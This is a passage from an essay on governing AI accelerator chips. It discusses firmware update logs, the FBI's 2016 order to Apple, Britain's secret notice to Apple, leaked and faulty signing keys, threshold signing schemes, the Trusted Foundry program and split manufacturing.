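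Closed source makes a suspicious release harder to identify. A vendor could log a special version as a bug fix for one customer. A rival government would see the version in the log and could demand an explanation, but it couldn't tell from a hash alone whether the fix was genuine. For governance firmware, a log entry should therefore point to source code and build instructions that are available when the entry appears, not 90 days later.

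The log entry must cover settings as well as code. Trail of Bits mentions an attack by its researchers that swaps an AI model's weights as the software loads them. Governance firmware could have a similar weakness if it read its computing limit from a separate file, because the vendor could then change one customer's limit from 10 hours to zero without changing the logged program.

A regulator could give reviewers time by requiring chips to wait, say, 30 days after a release enters the log before installing it. The chip wouldn't need a reliable clock, because the update could include two cosigned tree heads that both cover the release and have witnesses' timestamps at least 30 days apart. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, which a dishonest vendor could exploit by calling its special version urgent.

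Disconnected data centres can use the same bundles, carried in on a disk with the update. The chip can verify that a release was logged and cosigned, but it can't detect whether reviewers have since found a backdoor in that release or whether a newer one exists. It can store the highest version it has run and refuse older firmware, but this doesn't make the owner install anything new. An owner who found a useful flaw in the governance firmware could stay on that version indefinitely, and every proof would remain valid. Making licences expire unless the owner updates might deal with this, but it would increase the control that foreign owners already fear.

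Rival governments would also have to agree on witnesses. Suppose Washington chooses three, Beijing chooses three and both accept a neutral seventh, with a quorum of five. Every quorum would then include at least one witness chosen by each side, so neither government could help hide a release from the other. But if either government's three witnesses refused to sign, only four would be left and no chip could accept an update. Any rule that requires a signature from at least one of a government's witnesses also lets that government block every release, including fixes for flaws that attackers are already using.

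## Who signs the updates: the FBI's 2016 order to Apple and later failures of signing keys

A public log can show that a firmware release exists, but a chip installs the release because the release has a valid signature. Whoever controls the signing key can therefore change what a device does, even if its entire design is public. The Clipper chip used keys held in escrow to give the US government exceptional access, a built-in way to reach what a security system otherwise protects. In 2016 the FBI wanted access to an iPhone that had no escrowed key, so it asked a court to make Apple write and sign new software for the phone.

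### What the court ordered

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that Farook's employer, the county, had issued to him. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but it didn't have the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between guesses and could be set to erase its data after ten wrong ones.

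Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* on 16 February 2016. Apple's help had to do three things:

- disable the automatic erasure, whether or not Farook had turned it on;
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of typing them;
- remove any delay between guesses that came from software and not from the hardware.

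The order suggested that Apple write and sign a software image coded to run only on this phone. The image would run from the phone's working memory and leave the installed system and Farook's data unchanged. The FBI could load it at a government site, or Apple could keep the phone at its own site and let the FBI test passcodes remotely. Apple could use another method if the government agreed, and it had five business days to object that the work was too burdensome.

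With those protections gone, guessing would have been quick. Apple's hardware took about 80 milliseconds to test a passcode, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Six digits would take up to 22 hours.

The FBI could have hired programmers to write such software, but the phone would have rejected it. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) concedes that the FBI couldn't modify the phone's software without Apple's source code and its "private electronic signature".

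### One phone or many

Prosecutors called the order modest because the software would work on only one iPhone. Every iPhone has a unique identifier, and Apple's server includes that identifier in what it signs when a phone installs a new system. If a thief stole the software made for Farook's phone and changed the identifier, the signature would become invalid and other phones would refuse to run the software.

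Apple (2016) replied with a statement from one of its engineers, Erik Neuenschwander. He explained that Apple writes one operating system for each model, rather than for each phone, and personalises the signature during installation. Once the special system existed, adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably "take only minutes" for Apple, or for an intruder with enough access.

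These accounts are compatible. The finished file would have been useless on other phones because Apple's signature would tie it to one device, but Apple could sign a version for another phone whenever it chose or a court ordered it to. Apple estimated that the first phone would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Later phones of that model would take almost no work, so the burden on Apple, one of its main legal arguments, would be a much weaker objection the next time.

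Apple would very likely have faced similar demands in later cases. Its motion of 25 February, which *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016) reproduces in part, cited Manhattan's district attorney, who wanted access to 155 to 160 devices, and officials in Sacramento, who had well over 100. The FBI's director told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases.

### The arguments over compelled signing

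The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. That case's test considers how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy the burden is and whether its help is necessary. Prosecutors argued that Apple met all three conditions because it had written the software that blocked the search, it had about 100,000 employees and would be paid for its costs, and nobody else could sign an update. They also cited a 1980 appeal ruling that made a telephone company program its computers to trace calls.

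Apple argued that that precedent involved technicians typing instructions into equipment the telephone company already used to trace calls for its own purposes, whereas Apple would have to write software it had never made and considered dangerous. It also argued that the Act only fills gaps in procedure, that Congress had declined to give the government this power, and that making a company write code against its beliefs violated its freedom of speech.

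Apple also warned that if a court could make it write code to bypass a passcode, a later order might make it turn on a phone's microphone or location tracking. Prosecutors answered that judges would weigh each request on its facts. Apple's concern matters for AI chips because foreign owners fear functions that track a chip's location or restrict its use.

In a footnote to the government's reply, prosecutors went further than the order. They said they hadn't asked for Apple's source code and signing key because they thought Apple would find that less acceptable, but that handing them over might be an alternative if Apple preferred to do less work. They cited a case in which an appeal court had upheld penalties against a company that disobeyed an order that included surrendering a private encryption key. Apple treated the footnote as a threat with "catastrophic security implications".

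When a court orders a company to sign one file, the company's engineers know what is in it, but a government that has the signing key can sign any number of files for any device without asking or telling the company. An AI chip vendor that surrendered its key could no longer promise customers anything about future firmware.

No court settled these questions. On 21 March, a day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone, according to Choi's (2017) summary of the case. A week later, the US Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* announced that the government had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) withdrew Pym's order on 29 March and dismissed both sides' motions as moot. JURIST's *DOJ drops case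 against Apple after unlocking iPhone* (2016) mentions that a federal judge in New York had refused a similar request about a month earlier, but that decision doesn't bind other courts.

It is therefore unclear whether the All Writs Act could force Nvidia to sign special firmware. Congress could settle the question by passing a law authorizing such orders. The FBI's success in unlocking the iPhone without Apple's help is also a warning to regulators that someone with a device in a laboratory may find a way past its checks without any signature.

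### Britain's order to Apple

Apple could fight the 2016 order in public because the court published it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give companies technical capability notices, which require them to maintain an ability to help with investigations. But recipients may not reveal them, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that is suing over the notices.

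In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice covering data that users anywhere in the world stored in iCloud. Computer Weekly later reported that the notice concerned targeted requests for data, not bulk surveillance. Apple normally holds the keys to iCloud data and can decrypt the data for a lawful request. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys for most data on the user's devices, so Apple can't decrypt that data. Soon after the *Post*'s report, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain.

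The British government tried to keep even the resulting court case secret, arguing that revealing the claim or the parties would damage national security. Two judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears some national security cases, rejected that argument in April 2025 (Singh and Johnson, 2025). Newspapers later reported that Britain had withdrawn the notice after American pressure and issued a second one limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

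Officials still refused to confirm that any notice existed, and Britain's information regulator upheld that refusal in February 2026 (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The judges in Apple's new case quote a letter from two members of the US Congress (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). According to the letter, Britain let Apple brief the US vice-president, the attorney general and their staff but forbade it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

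On 19 November 2026, 21 months after the first newspaper report, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had been given a notice. Its reasons wouldn't help much in a case without leaks. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that government sources had briefed *The Times* and the *Financial Times* with official approval, so confirmation would tell hostile parties little that was new. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that a government witness gave no detail when claiming that an investigation into the press reports had identified no such source.

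The notice's content remains secret, and the tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. On 21 November, new British users still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection.

None of this proves that Apple signed altered software for Britain. Apple says it has never built a backdoor, and Martin concludes that Apple apparently complied by withdrawing the feature (*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). A government spokesperson told him that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. The case is better evidence that a democratic government can order a company to preserve or change what its products do, and forbid it to tell customers or a foreign legislature.

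British users could see that a menu option had disappeared, but the owner of an AI chip might see nothing if a government ordered the vendor to add a dormant shutdown command. Mandatory logging would expose the release even if the law stopped the vendor from explaining it. A government could respond by banning the chip, as it could ban an encrypted phone, but the ban would be public.

### Leaked keys, test keys and a faulty check

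A signing key can also fail without any court order. Attackers stole files from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, in 2023 and published them after an attempt at extortion. Binarly (2023), a firmware security company, found private keys in the files. Some signed firmware for 57 products. Others, for 166 products, worked with Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a computer runs. (Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* gives 116 for the second group, but Binarly did the analysis and its own page has the higher figure.)

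Each affected product contains a permanent record of the Boot Guard key it should trust, so MSI could make a new key for future computers but couldn't replace the old one in computers already sold. On those machines, a valid signature no longer proves that MSI approved the firmware. Intel told ServeTheHome that it was investigating (*Intel Boot Guard OEM private key allegedly leaked*, 2023).

In July 2024 researchers disclosed a different kind of mistake, called PKfail. PC makers had bought firmware from a supplier, AMI, that included a sample of the top-level key for secure boot. They were supposed to replace it with a secret key of their own, but many didn't, and hundreds of models from several well-known brands shipped with keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". The private half of one of these keys had leaked. Anyone who had it could authorise their own software on the affected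 machines, including those from competing companies.

In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw that let them make altered microcode that AMD's processors would accept, without stealing a signing key. Microcode is the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, and AMD's processors are meant to accept it only if AMD has signed it. But the signature check used an unsuitable function in place of a secure hash, and AMD had taken that function's key from a published example. The flaw affected several generations of processors, going back to 2017, and could undermine AMD's confidential-computing protections, including attestation. AMD has issued fixes.

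An attacker needed administrator access to the machine to exploit AMD's flaw. The owner of an AI chip always has that access, so a similar flaw in the chip would worry a regulator more than the owner.

| Failure | Would public review probably have caught it? | What else would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSI's leaked keys | No, because the keys were secret and the design could have been perfect | Splitting each key among several holders; a way to replace it |
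| PKfail's test keys | Yes, if reviewers had checked which keys finished products trusted | An automatic test before shipping |
| AMD's signature check | Yes, because a cryptographer reading the code would probably have recognised both mistakes | An independent audit before manufacture |

PKfail also shows that public access to firmware does little good if nobody examines it. The warning label was in firmware that anyone could download, and a 2016 vulnerability notice had described the same mistake in some Lenovo computers, yet products with the sample keys were still appearing in 2024. AMD's checking process, by contrast, was closed, so outsiders had to work out how it operated before they could find its flaw.

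Public review could have revealed in advance that nobody could replace a leaked Boot Guard key in MSI's products. A large buyer might then have asked for a better design.

### Safeguards and their costs

Designers can limit the power of whoever signs updates in several ways, and each safeguard creates a new problem.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several signers | Compelling one company or stealing one key | Slower releases, and unwilling signers can block a fix |
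| Owner consent | Installing an update against the owner's wishes | A dishonest owner can keep a flawed version |
| Mandatory logging | Giving one customer a secret version | Permanent keys and more code in ROM, and witnesses that must keep running |
| No device-specific updates | Targeting one customer | No test or repair versions for single chips |
| Public delay | Installing a bad release before anyone has read it | Attackers can study a fix before chips receive it |
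| Rollback protection | Reinstalling an old version with known flaws | No return to an older version after a bad update |

Owner consent depends on who counts as the owner. Farook's phone belonged to the county, which had agreed to the search, so requiring an owner's signature of the kind Caliptra supports wouldn't have stopped the FBI. Requiring the user's passcode might have stopped it. The security module in Google's Pixel 2, released in 2017, refuses new firmware unless someone enters the user's passcode. Google adopted this rule partly so that its own employees couldn't be forced to help an attacker.

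Apple's system let prosecutors promise that the special software would run on only one phone. Under a ban on device-specific updates, phones would accept only releases signed for a whole model. Apple would then have had to sign software that could attack every iPhone 5C, and a judge would probably have hesitated to approve that. But if the judge had approved it anyway, or a thief had obtained the software, the damage would have been far greater. The ban also has a loophole, because a general release can contain an instruction that takes effect on only one chip. Reviewers need the source code to find such an instruction.

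Rollback protection can also work against an honest owner. The chip usually stores the minimum version it will accept, often in one-time fuses, so a vendor acting under orders could release a restrictive version and raise the minimum so that the owner could not reinstall an earlier one. It would help if the chip installed a new release at once but raised the minimum only after a few weeks, and only if reviewers had found no serious problem.

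### Three signatures out of five

Requiring several signers addresses both compulsion and theft, because no organisation can approve an update alone. The chip could store five public keys and accept a release only with valid signatures from any three. This scheme is easy to understand, and outsiders can see who signed each release.

Alternatively, the chip could store one public key while five organisations hold shares of the matching private key s. A common method hides s in a curve:

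f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Here a and b are random, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The five organisations receive the values f(1) to f(5). Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, which is f(0). Two points reveal nothing about s, because every possible s has a curve that passes through them. Threshold signing protocols let three organisations produce a signature together without reconstructing s. In the Clipper system, by contrast, the police machine reassembled the whole unit key.

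Threshold signing produces an ordinary signature, so it could in principle work with chips already in use. But their vendor has held the whole key since manufacture, and nobody could confirm that the vendor had deleted every copy after splitting the key. For new chips, the five organisations could generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never existed in one place.

Suppose each signer is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five can sign is

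10(0.9³)(0.1²) + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 0.9⁵ = 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 ≈ 99.1%

The terms cover exactly three, four and five available signers. If each signer also has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls at least three is

10(0.05³)(0.95²) + 5(0.05⁴)(0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A single signer would be available only 90% of the time and compromised 5% of the time, so requiring three of five signers is better on both counts. A lower threshold would improve availability but make compromise more likely, and a higher one would do the opposite.

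| Signatures needed | Signing succeeds | Attacker controls enough signers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

These figures assume that the signers review each update as well as protect their keys. If four of them sign whatever the vendor sends, the scheme still stops a thief with one stolen key, but it never stops a vendor acting under a secret order. Each signer needs the source code, a reproducible build, and enough staff to examine the changes. As with logging, the chip's ROM must enforce the signing rule. If the signature check is faulty, as AMD's was, requiring more signers adds no protection.

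### When the signers share a government

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the signers fail independently. Five companies in the same country don't meet that condition, because one government can give all five the same order and forbid them to discuss it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the government does this, and the earlier independent risks also remain. The chance that at least three signers fall is then

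0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012 ≈ 5.1%

That is about 44 times the earlier figure and no better than having one signer. Adding more signers from the same country would hardly change it. Signers in different countries can also share a weakness, for instance if all five keep their keys in the same model of security device.

For a treaty between the United States and China, two signers might come from each country and one from a neutral state. Neither government could then approve a release with only its own signers. If one government's signers refused, the other three could still approve the release, but all three would have to be available, and the chance of that is 0.9³, or 73%.

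The arrangement is weaker than it looks against a determined government. If Washington can direct its own two signers, it needs only one of the other three. With a 5% chance of compromising each, it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Five signers from five countries would do better. A government that controlled one signer would need two of the other four, and the probability of getting them is about 1.4%. Requiring four signatures in the two-two-one arrangement would reduce the risk to about 0.7%, but then either government that had two signers could block every update by telling both to refuse.

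The 5% figures are illustrative, and an intelligence agency determined to get a signature might do much better. A neutral signer would come under particular pressure because its vote would often decide the outcome.

### Urgent patches and slow consent

Any delay that gives people time to object to an update also gives attackers time to exploit known flaws. Once the corrected firmware is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing it with the old version. If chips must wait 30 days to install the update and attackers need 10 days to develop an attack, the chips are exposed for 20 days.

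The vendor could show the fix only to the signers and publish just its hash until most chips had installed it. That would shorten the exposure, but the public would have to trust the signers in the meantime.

A two-speed rule might be a reasonable compromise. With two American signers, two Chinese and one neutral, ordinary releases could need three signatures and a 30-day public wait, and urgent ones four signatures and a two-day wait. Any four signers include at least one from each government, so neither side could rush through a change that both of the other side's signers had refused. If one government withheld both its signatures, the patch could still go through the 30-day route, but a hostile government could keep the other side's chips exposed for a month this way.

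The 30 days are useful only if somebody can act on what reviewers find. The rule might let any two signers cancel a waiting release, but this would also let each government veto ordinary releases. A milder rule could let two signers pause a release once, for another 30 days, while they publish their objection.

A chip's owner has good reason to immediately install a patch that stops outsiders from stealing an AI model from the chip, but gains by withholding consent to a patch that stops the owner from running unlicensed work. The owner may then claim to be still reviewing the code. Expiring licences would eventually force the update, and announcing the deadline in advance would still give the owner time to inspect the patch and object in public.

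Designers can make these conflicts rarer by keeping governance firmware small and separate from the software that improves speed or supports new AI models. That software changes often, and owners want the improvements quickly. A short program that checks licences and signs reports might need an update only about once a year, and five organisations could realistically read all the changes.

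## Controlling the factory: the US Trusted Foundry program and split manufacturing

Several organisations could read every line of an accelerator's governance firmware and still know very little about the silicon that runs it. Publishing the RTL as well wouldn't help if someone altered a mask or a file that the mask maker relies on.

The US Defense Department has spent more than twenty years on this problem, because its weapons contain custom chips that it can't make itself. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) presented the findings of 27 experts from government, the chip industry, defence contractors and universities. They rated the risk that someone could secretly alter a custom military chip at each stage of its production. The table pairs their ratings with examples of what someone could change.

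| Entry point | Example of a change | Panel's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design software | The program that turns RTL into gates adds some of its own | High |
| Licensed blocks | A supplier hides a function in a block the vendor can't read | High |
| Masks | One mask differs from the approved layout | Medium to low |
| Wafer fabrication | The foundry uses a second set of masks for some wafers | Medium to low |
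| Packaging | Someone swaps a chip or adds one | High |
| Testing and provisioning | Someone copies keys or leaves debugging unlocked | High |

The panel rated masks and wafers lowest because leading-edge plants are highly automated and measure everything, so an adversary would find it extremely hard to change something unnoticed. That reasoning is good for an intruder or a bribed engineer, but a foreign owner of AI chips would worry about the foundry's management, or a government that can give the foundry orders. The reasoning is much weaker against those adversaries because the foundry takes the measurements that are supposed to reveal the change.

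### A factory with security clearances

The NSA used to run its own chip plant. By 2005 the plant was obsolete, and keeping it near the state of the art was prohibitively expensive, according to *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside advisers. The board also warned that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", because neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect changes to a chip. If so, the government had to control the factory that made its chips.

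The Trusted Foundry program began in 2004, when the Pentagon and the NSA hired IBM, the only US-based company that could meet their leading-edge needs, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress (Mak, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, 2015). The government paid in advance for a set number of production runs each year and lost any it didn't use. IBM's plant needed enough staff with security clearances to protect the work, though automation reduced the number required. The program cost $39.5 million in 2009, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010).

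From 2006 the Pentagon also accredited other companies for chip design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing. By August 2014 it had 64 trusted suppliers, but only IBM offered leading-edge processes, and weapons makers hardly used the other suppliers.

The *Trusted Supplier Program* page of the Defense Microelectronics Activity, which accredits suppliers, defines trust as confidence gained by assessing the "integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The assessors don't examine the chip itself. Coleman's panel concluded that the program mainly keeps secrets from leaking and assumes, without checking, that good commercial practice will prevent tampering. The panel wrote that it is reasonable to believe cleared staff haven't sabotaged a chip, but impossible to prove it.

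### The sale to GlobalFoundries

IBM's chip business lost so much money that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States but belonged to an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The deal closed in July 2015.

The Pentagon had no other source, and an official at the House Armed Services Committee hearing *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015) estimated that losing access to the plant would cost the department more than $1 billion. The department bought less than 1% of the world's chips, so it had little influence over chipmakers. According to a later Department of Defense budget document, about 30% of major weapons programs relied on the Trusted Foundry.

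The government reviewed the sale because the buyer was foreign. According to the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, GlobalFoundries had to put the business into a separate American subsidiary under a special security agreement. The machines and most of the staff presumably stayed the same, but the government needed new safeguards because a foreign state, though a friendly one, could now direct the business.

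The plant was also falling behind. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the Pentagon's only trusted leading-edge supplier could make chips no smaller than 32 nanometres in 2017. (Smaller numbers mean newer processes, though they no longer measure any particular part of a transistor.) Mark Lewis, a Pentagon research official quoted by MilitarySpot, complained that some chips from trusted foundries were two generations behind commercial ones. He also thought that insiders who had passed clearance checks often posed the biggest threat. GlobalFoundries won accreditation for a 12-nanometre process in March 2023, and the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. By then Nvidia was selling the H100, which TSMC makes on a 4-nanometre-class process.

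### From trusting people to trusting data

The Pentagon decided to use ordinary commercial foundries and ask them for evidence, an approach it called quantifiable assurance. Coleman describes this as a shift from trusting humans to trusting data. A modern plant records what happens to every batch of wafers. In those records, an unexplained delay might mean someone had time to tamper with a batch, and a surplus of wafers might mean the foundry was making extra chips.

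In a pilot, two defence contractors sent three chip designs through plants run by Intel and GlobalFoundries. The foundries finished the wafers in May 2023 and supplied the data the government had requested. Most of the data already existed, but formats varied and reviewers had to go through it by hand. The reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. Companies' reluctance to share proprietary information was a major obstacle.

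The Pentagon had already met the same obstacle with a military GPS receiver. It required its suppliers to hand over the complete design so that government engineers could rebuild and verify it, but the suppliers left out critical parts because of confidentiality agreements with the owners of licensed circuit blocks. Huawei similarly sent British reviewers incomplete source code at first. A regulator should expect trouble getting full designs from Nvidia, since even the Pentagon couldn't get one for a chip it was paying for.

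The change has also been slow. Merritt reported in 2017 that the government hoped to use several leading-edge plants by 2019. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that officials had missed a January 2021 legal deadline for setting the necessary standards, and that the NSA had declined to help lead the work because it couldn't expand its capacity in time. Coleman's panel still considered the method a prototype in 2023, and objected to its name because "assurance cannot be measured or quantified". The panel recommended using both approaches, with clearances to protect secrets and data to detect tampering.

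The Department of Defense's current policy, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), directs officials to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when they can. Otherwise, they may rely on "evidence-based assurance" or another risk-based method that the head of their part of the department has approved.

The older scheme is still running. It had 83 trusted suppliers in September 2023, 16 of them foundries (Chesebrough, 2023). That month GlobalFoundries' business won its third ten-year contract, worth up to $3.1 billion, though only $17.3 million came up front (Munoz, *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*). In 2024 IBM, which no longer owned the plants, won a ten-year, $576 million contract to create a "trusted enclave" at sites in Vermont, New York and Canada (Washington Technology, *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract*, 2024). Nobody seems to know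 what it would cost to extend such protection to a leading-edge plant. Coleman's panel heard estimates from $200 million to $5 billion and found none of them credible without more analysis.

### Hiding the wiring from the foundry

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched another American research effort, the Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) program, to develop split manufacturing, which would reduce the need to trust the foundry. IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011), a set of slides for prospective researchers, gave the aim as "near absolute security assurance" from commercial foundries.

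A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. In split manufacturing:

1. The designer divides the layout at one of the metal layers.
2. An advanced foundry, which the designer doesn't trust, makes the transistors and the lowest wiring.
3. A second factory, which the designer does trust, adds the remaining wiring. It can be much less advanced, because the upper wires are thicker.

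The first foundry sees millions of gates but not how they all connect, which makes a precise attack harder. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer, told the 2015 House hearing that a hidden kill switch would take a lot of information about the design, whereas one faulty transistor might be enough to make a chip fail at random. Split manufacturing therefore protects better against a secret function than against simple sabotage.

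In principle the missing wires are very hard to guess. If 20 outputs each connect to one of 20 inputs, there are

20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸

possible arrangements. But design software places connected gates close together, because short wires are faster and take up less space, so an attacker can start by joining whatever is nearby. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) concluded that a simple split "falls short of ensuring security", and that a later attack, which matched many connections at once, had defeated most of the defences proposed until then.

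Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network on such clues. On a standard set of test circuits, it was 1.21 times as accurate as the matching attack when the split was at the first metal layer and 1.12 times as accurate at the third, in less than 1% of the running time. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) found that results across the field varied enormously, with some researchers claiming to recover circuits almost perfectly and others recovering very little. The studies used different circuits, split layers and assumptions about what the attacker knew, and larger circuits tend to be harder to recover. An attacker may need only a small part of the circuit, such as the signature check.

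Split manufacturing protects open designs even less. Perez and Pagliarini note that a foundry that already has the netlist can easily work out the part of the design withheld from it, which "completely nullifies" the protection. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish RTL rather than the final netlist, but a foundry could run that RTL through design software and look for similar groups of gates in the chip. Split manufacturing depends on keeping the design secret, and publishing the RTL reveals most of it. A vendor could publish the RTL and keep a randomised layout secret, but outsiders would then have the same trouble checking a finished chip as they have with OpenTitan.

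The two factories' processes must also fit together. A vertical connection from the upper factory has to land on a wire from the lower one, with a margin on each side:

wire width ≥ connection width + 2 × margin

If the upper factory's smallest connection were 70 nanometres wide and needed a 10-nanometre margin on each side, the wires beneath would have to be at least 90 nanometres wide. The finest wires in a leading-edge chip are under 20 nanometres wide. Splitting lower in the stack hides more of the circuit but wastes more area. Memory blocks typically use the first four or five metal layers, so a split within those layers means redesigning the blocks.

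Test chips have done reasonably well. Perez and Pagliarini cite designs with almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5%. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) mentions demonstrations at 130 and 28 nanometres. Samsung did the second between its own plants in Texas and South Korea, so it tested the engineering but not cooperation between rivals. A large accelerator would be a harder test, because the two factories' yields multiply. If 80% of chips survived the first factory and 90% of those survived the second, 72% would work, and the factories might well disagree about which of them had caused the failures.

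### Where AI chips come from

TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators. Split manufacturing would require it to let another company finish its most advanced wafers, which it has no commercial reason to do. No accelerator on sale is known to be made this way. The realistic option for the US government has been to bring TSMC's production to the United States.

| Stage | Main location in late 2026 |
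| --- | --- |
| Design and design software | Mostly American companies |
| Masks | Mostly TSMC's own shops in Taiwan |
| Wafer fabrication | Mostly Taiwan, with some in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly Taiwan |
| Testing and provisioning | Probably mostly Taiwan and other parts of Asia |

TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made there. But wafers have to be packaged, and TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging was in Taiwan. Amkor, a packaging contractor, planned to start production in 2028 at a large plant in Arizona. Intel already packaged advanced chips in New Mexico, though mainly its own. GAO's progress report on federally subsidised chip projects (GAO, 2026) described the United States as reliant on other countries.

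The United States has started with the wrong stage, judging by the ratings of Coleman's panel. The panel rated wafer fabrication as one of the two safest stages, and packaging, testing and configuration, which remain largely abroad, as high-risk. Starting with fabrication makes more sense as insurance against a war or blockade that cuts off Taiwan.

### Trusted by whom

At the 2015 hearing, Representative Jackie Speier imagined the screens on American warships going dark in the South China Sea because the Chinese army had put a kill switch in their radar chips five years earlier. A Chinese official could tell the same story about an American-made accelerator that stops working during a crisis over Taiwan. Making the accelerator in an accredited American factory would make that story more plausible, for the same reasons that Washington trusts the factory's cleared staff: they have passed US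 government checks and have legal duties to that government.

Making the chips in Taiwan wouldn't solve the trust problem either, because Beijing claims the island and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei when American rules required it. Chips from a Chinese foundry would reassure Beijing, but Washington would have no way to know whether their governance functions worked. Under a treaty that covered both countries' chips, each government would have to rely on factories that the other could influence.

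Second sourcing means having two foundries make the same design. The Pentagon has funded research into moving designs between foundries, mainly in case it loses a supplier. Rival states could use second sourcing as a check, by having one chip made in each country and requiring both to sign every attestation. This would make attestations much harder to forge, but it would also make sabotage easier, because either chip could stop the machine by failing to sign. Suppose each chip has an independent 5% chance of containing a malicious change. Forging an attestation would require both chips to be malicious, and the chance of that is 0.05² = 0.25%. Sabotage would require only one, and the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%.

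Having rival countries each make their own security chips is practical only for small chips. A separate chip like OpenTitan can use an older process available in many countries, including China. Caliptra is built into the accelerator, so the same foundry makes both, and adapting a whole accelerator for a second leading-edge foundry would be a very expensive redesign. Regulators therefore face a choice between a built-in block, which is harder to bypass, and a separate chip, which each country can make for itself. A third option is to put separately made security chips inside the accelerator's package, but everyone would then have to trust the packaging plant.

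Under joint oversight, inspectors from both sides would work in the factory. Coleman's panel praised the Trusted Foundry program for having independent assessors work beside the supplier, and inspectors from rival states could do something similar. But TSMC guards its process secrets, and the US government restricts China's access to advanced chipmaking, so it would be unlikely to let Chinese engineers watch how a leading-edge plant works. The inspectors would also depend on the foundry's own records unless they could take measurements or choose wafers at random.

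Inspectors from both sides might have more success monitoring a few rooms than the whole plant. Mask makers routinely compare each finished mask with the layout file, and the inspectors could watch that comparison and seal the masks. They could also attend key provisioning, as officers from both escrow agencies did when a contractor programmed the Clipper chips. Watching these two steps would reveal little about how TSMC makes transistors. Someone would still have to make sure that the foundry used the sealed masks for every wafer, and that nobody swapped a chip on its way to the packaging plant.

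## Inspecting finished chips for hidden changes

Even if inspectors seal the masks and watch key provisioning, someone has to open a finished chip and compare its circuits with the design to find out what is in it. In 2005 the Defense Science Board doubted that this could reliably reveal a hardware Trojan, but microscopes and image software are much better now. Researchers who test these tools have to plant the changes themselves, because there is no well-documented public case of a foundry adding a Trojan to a customer's chip.

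### Forty changes in four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the main public test. Moos had designed four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, so the group had both the chips and their full layouts. Even the newest process is more than a decade old.

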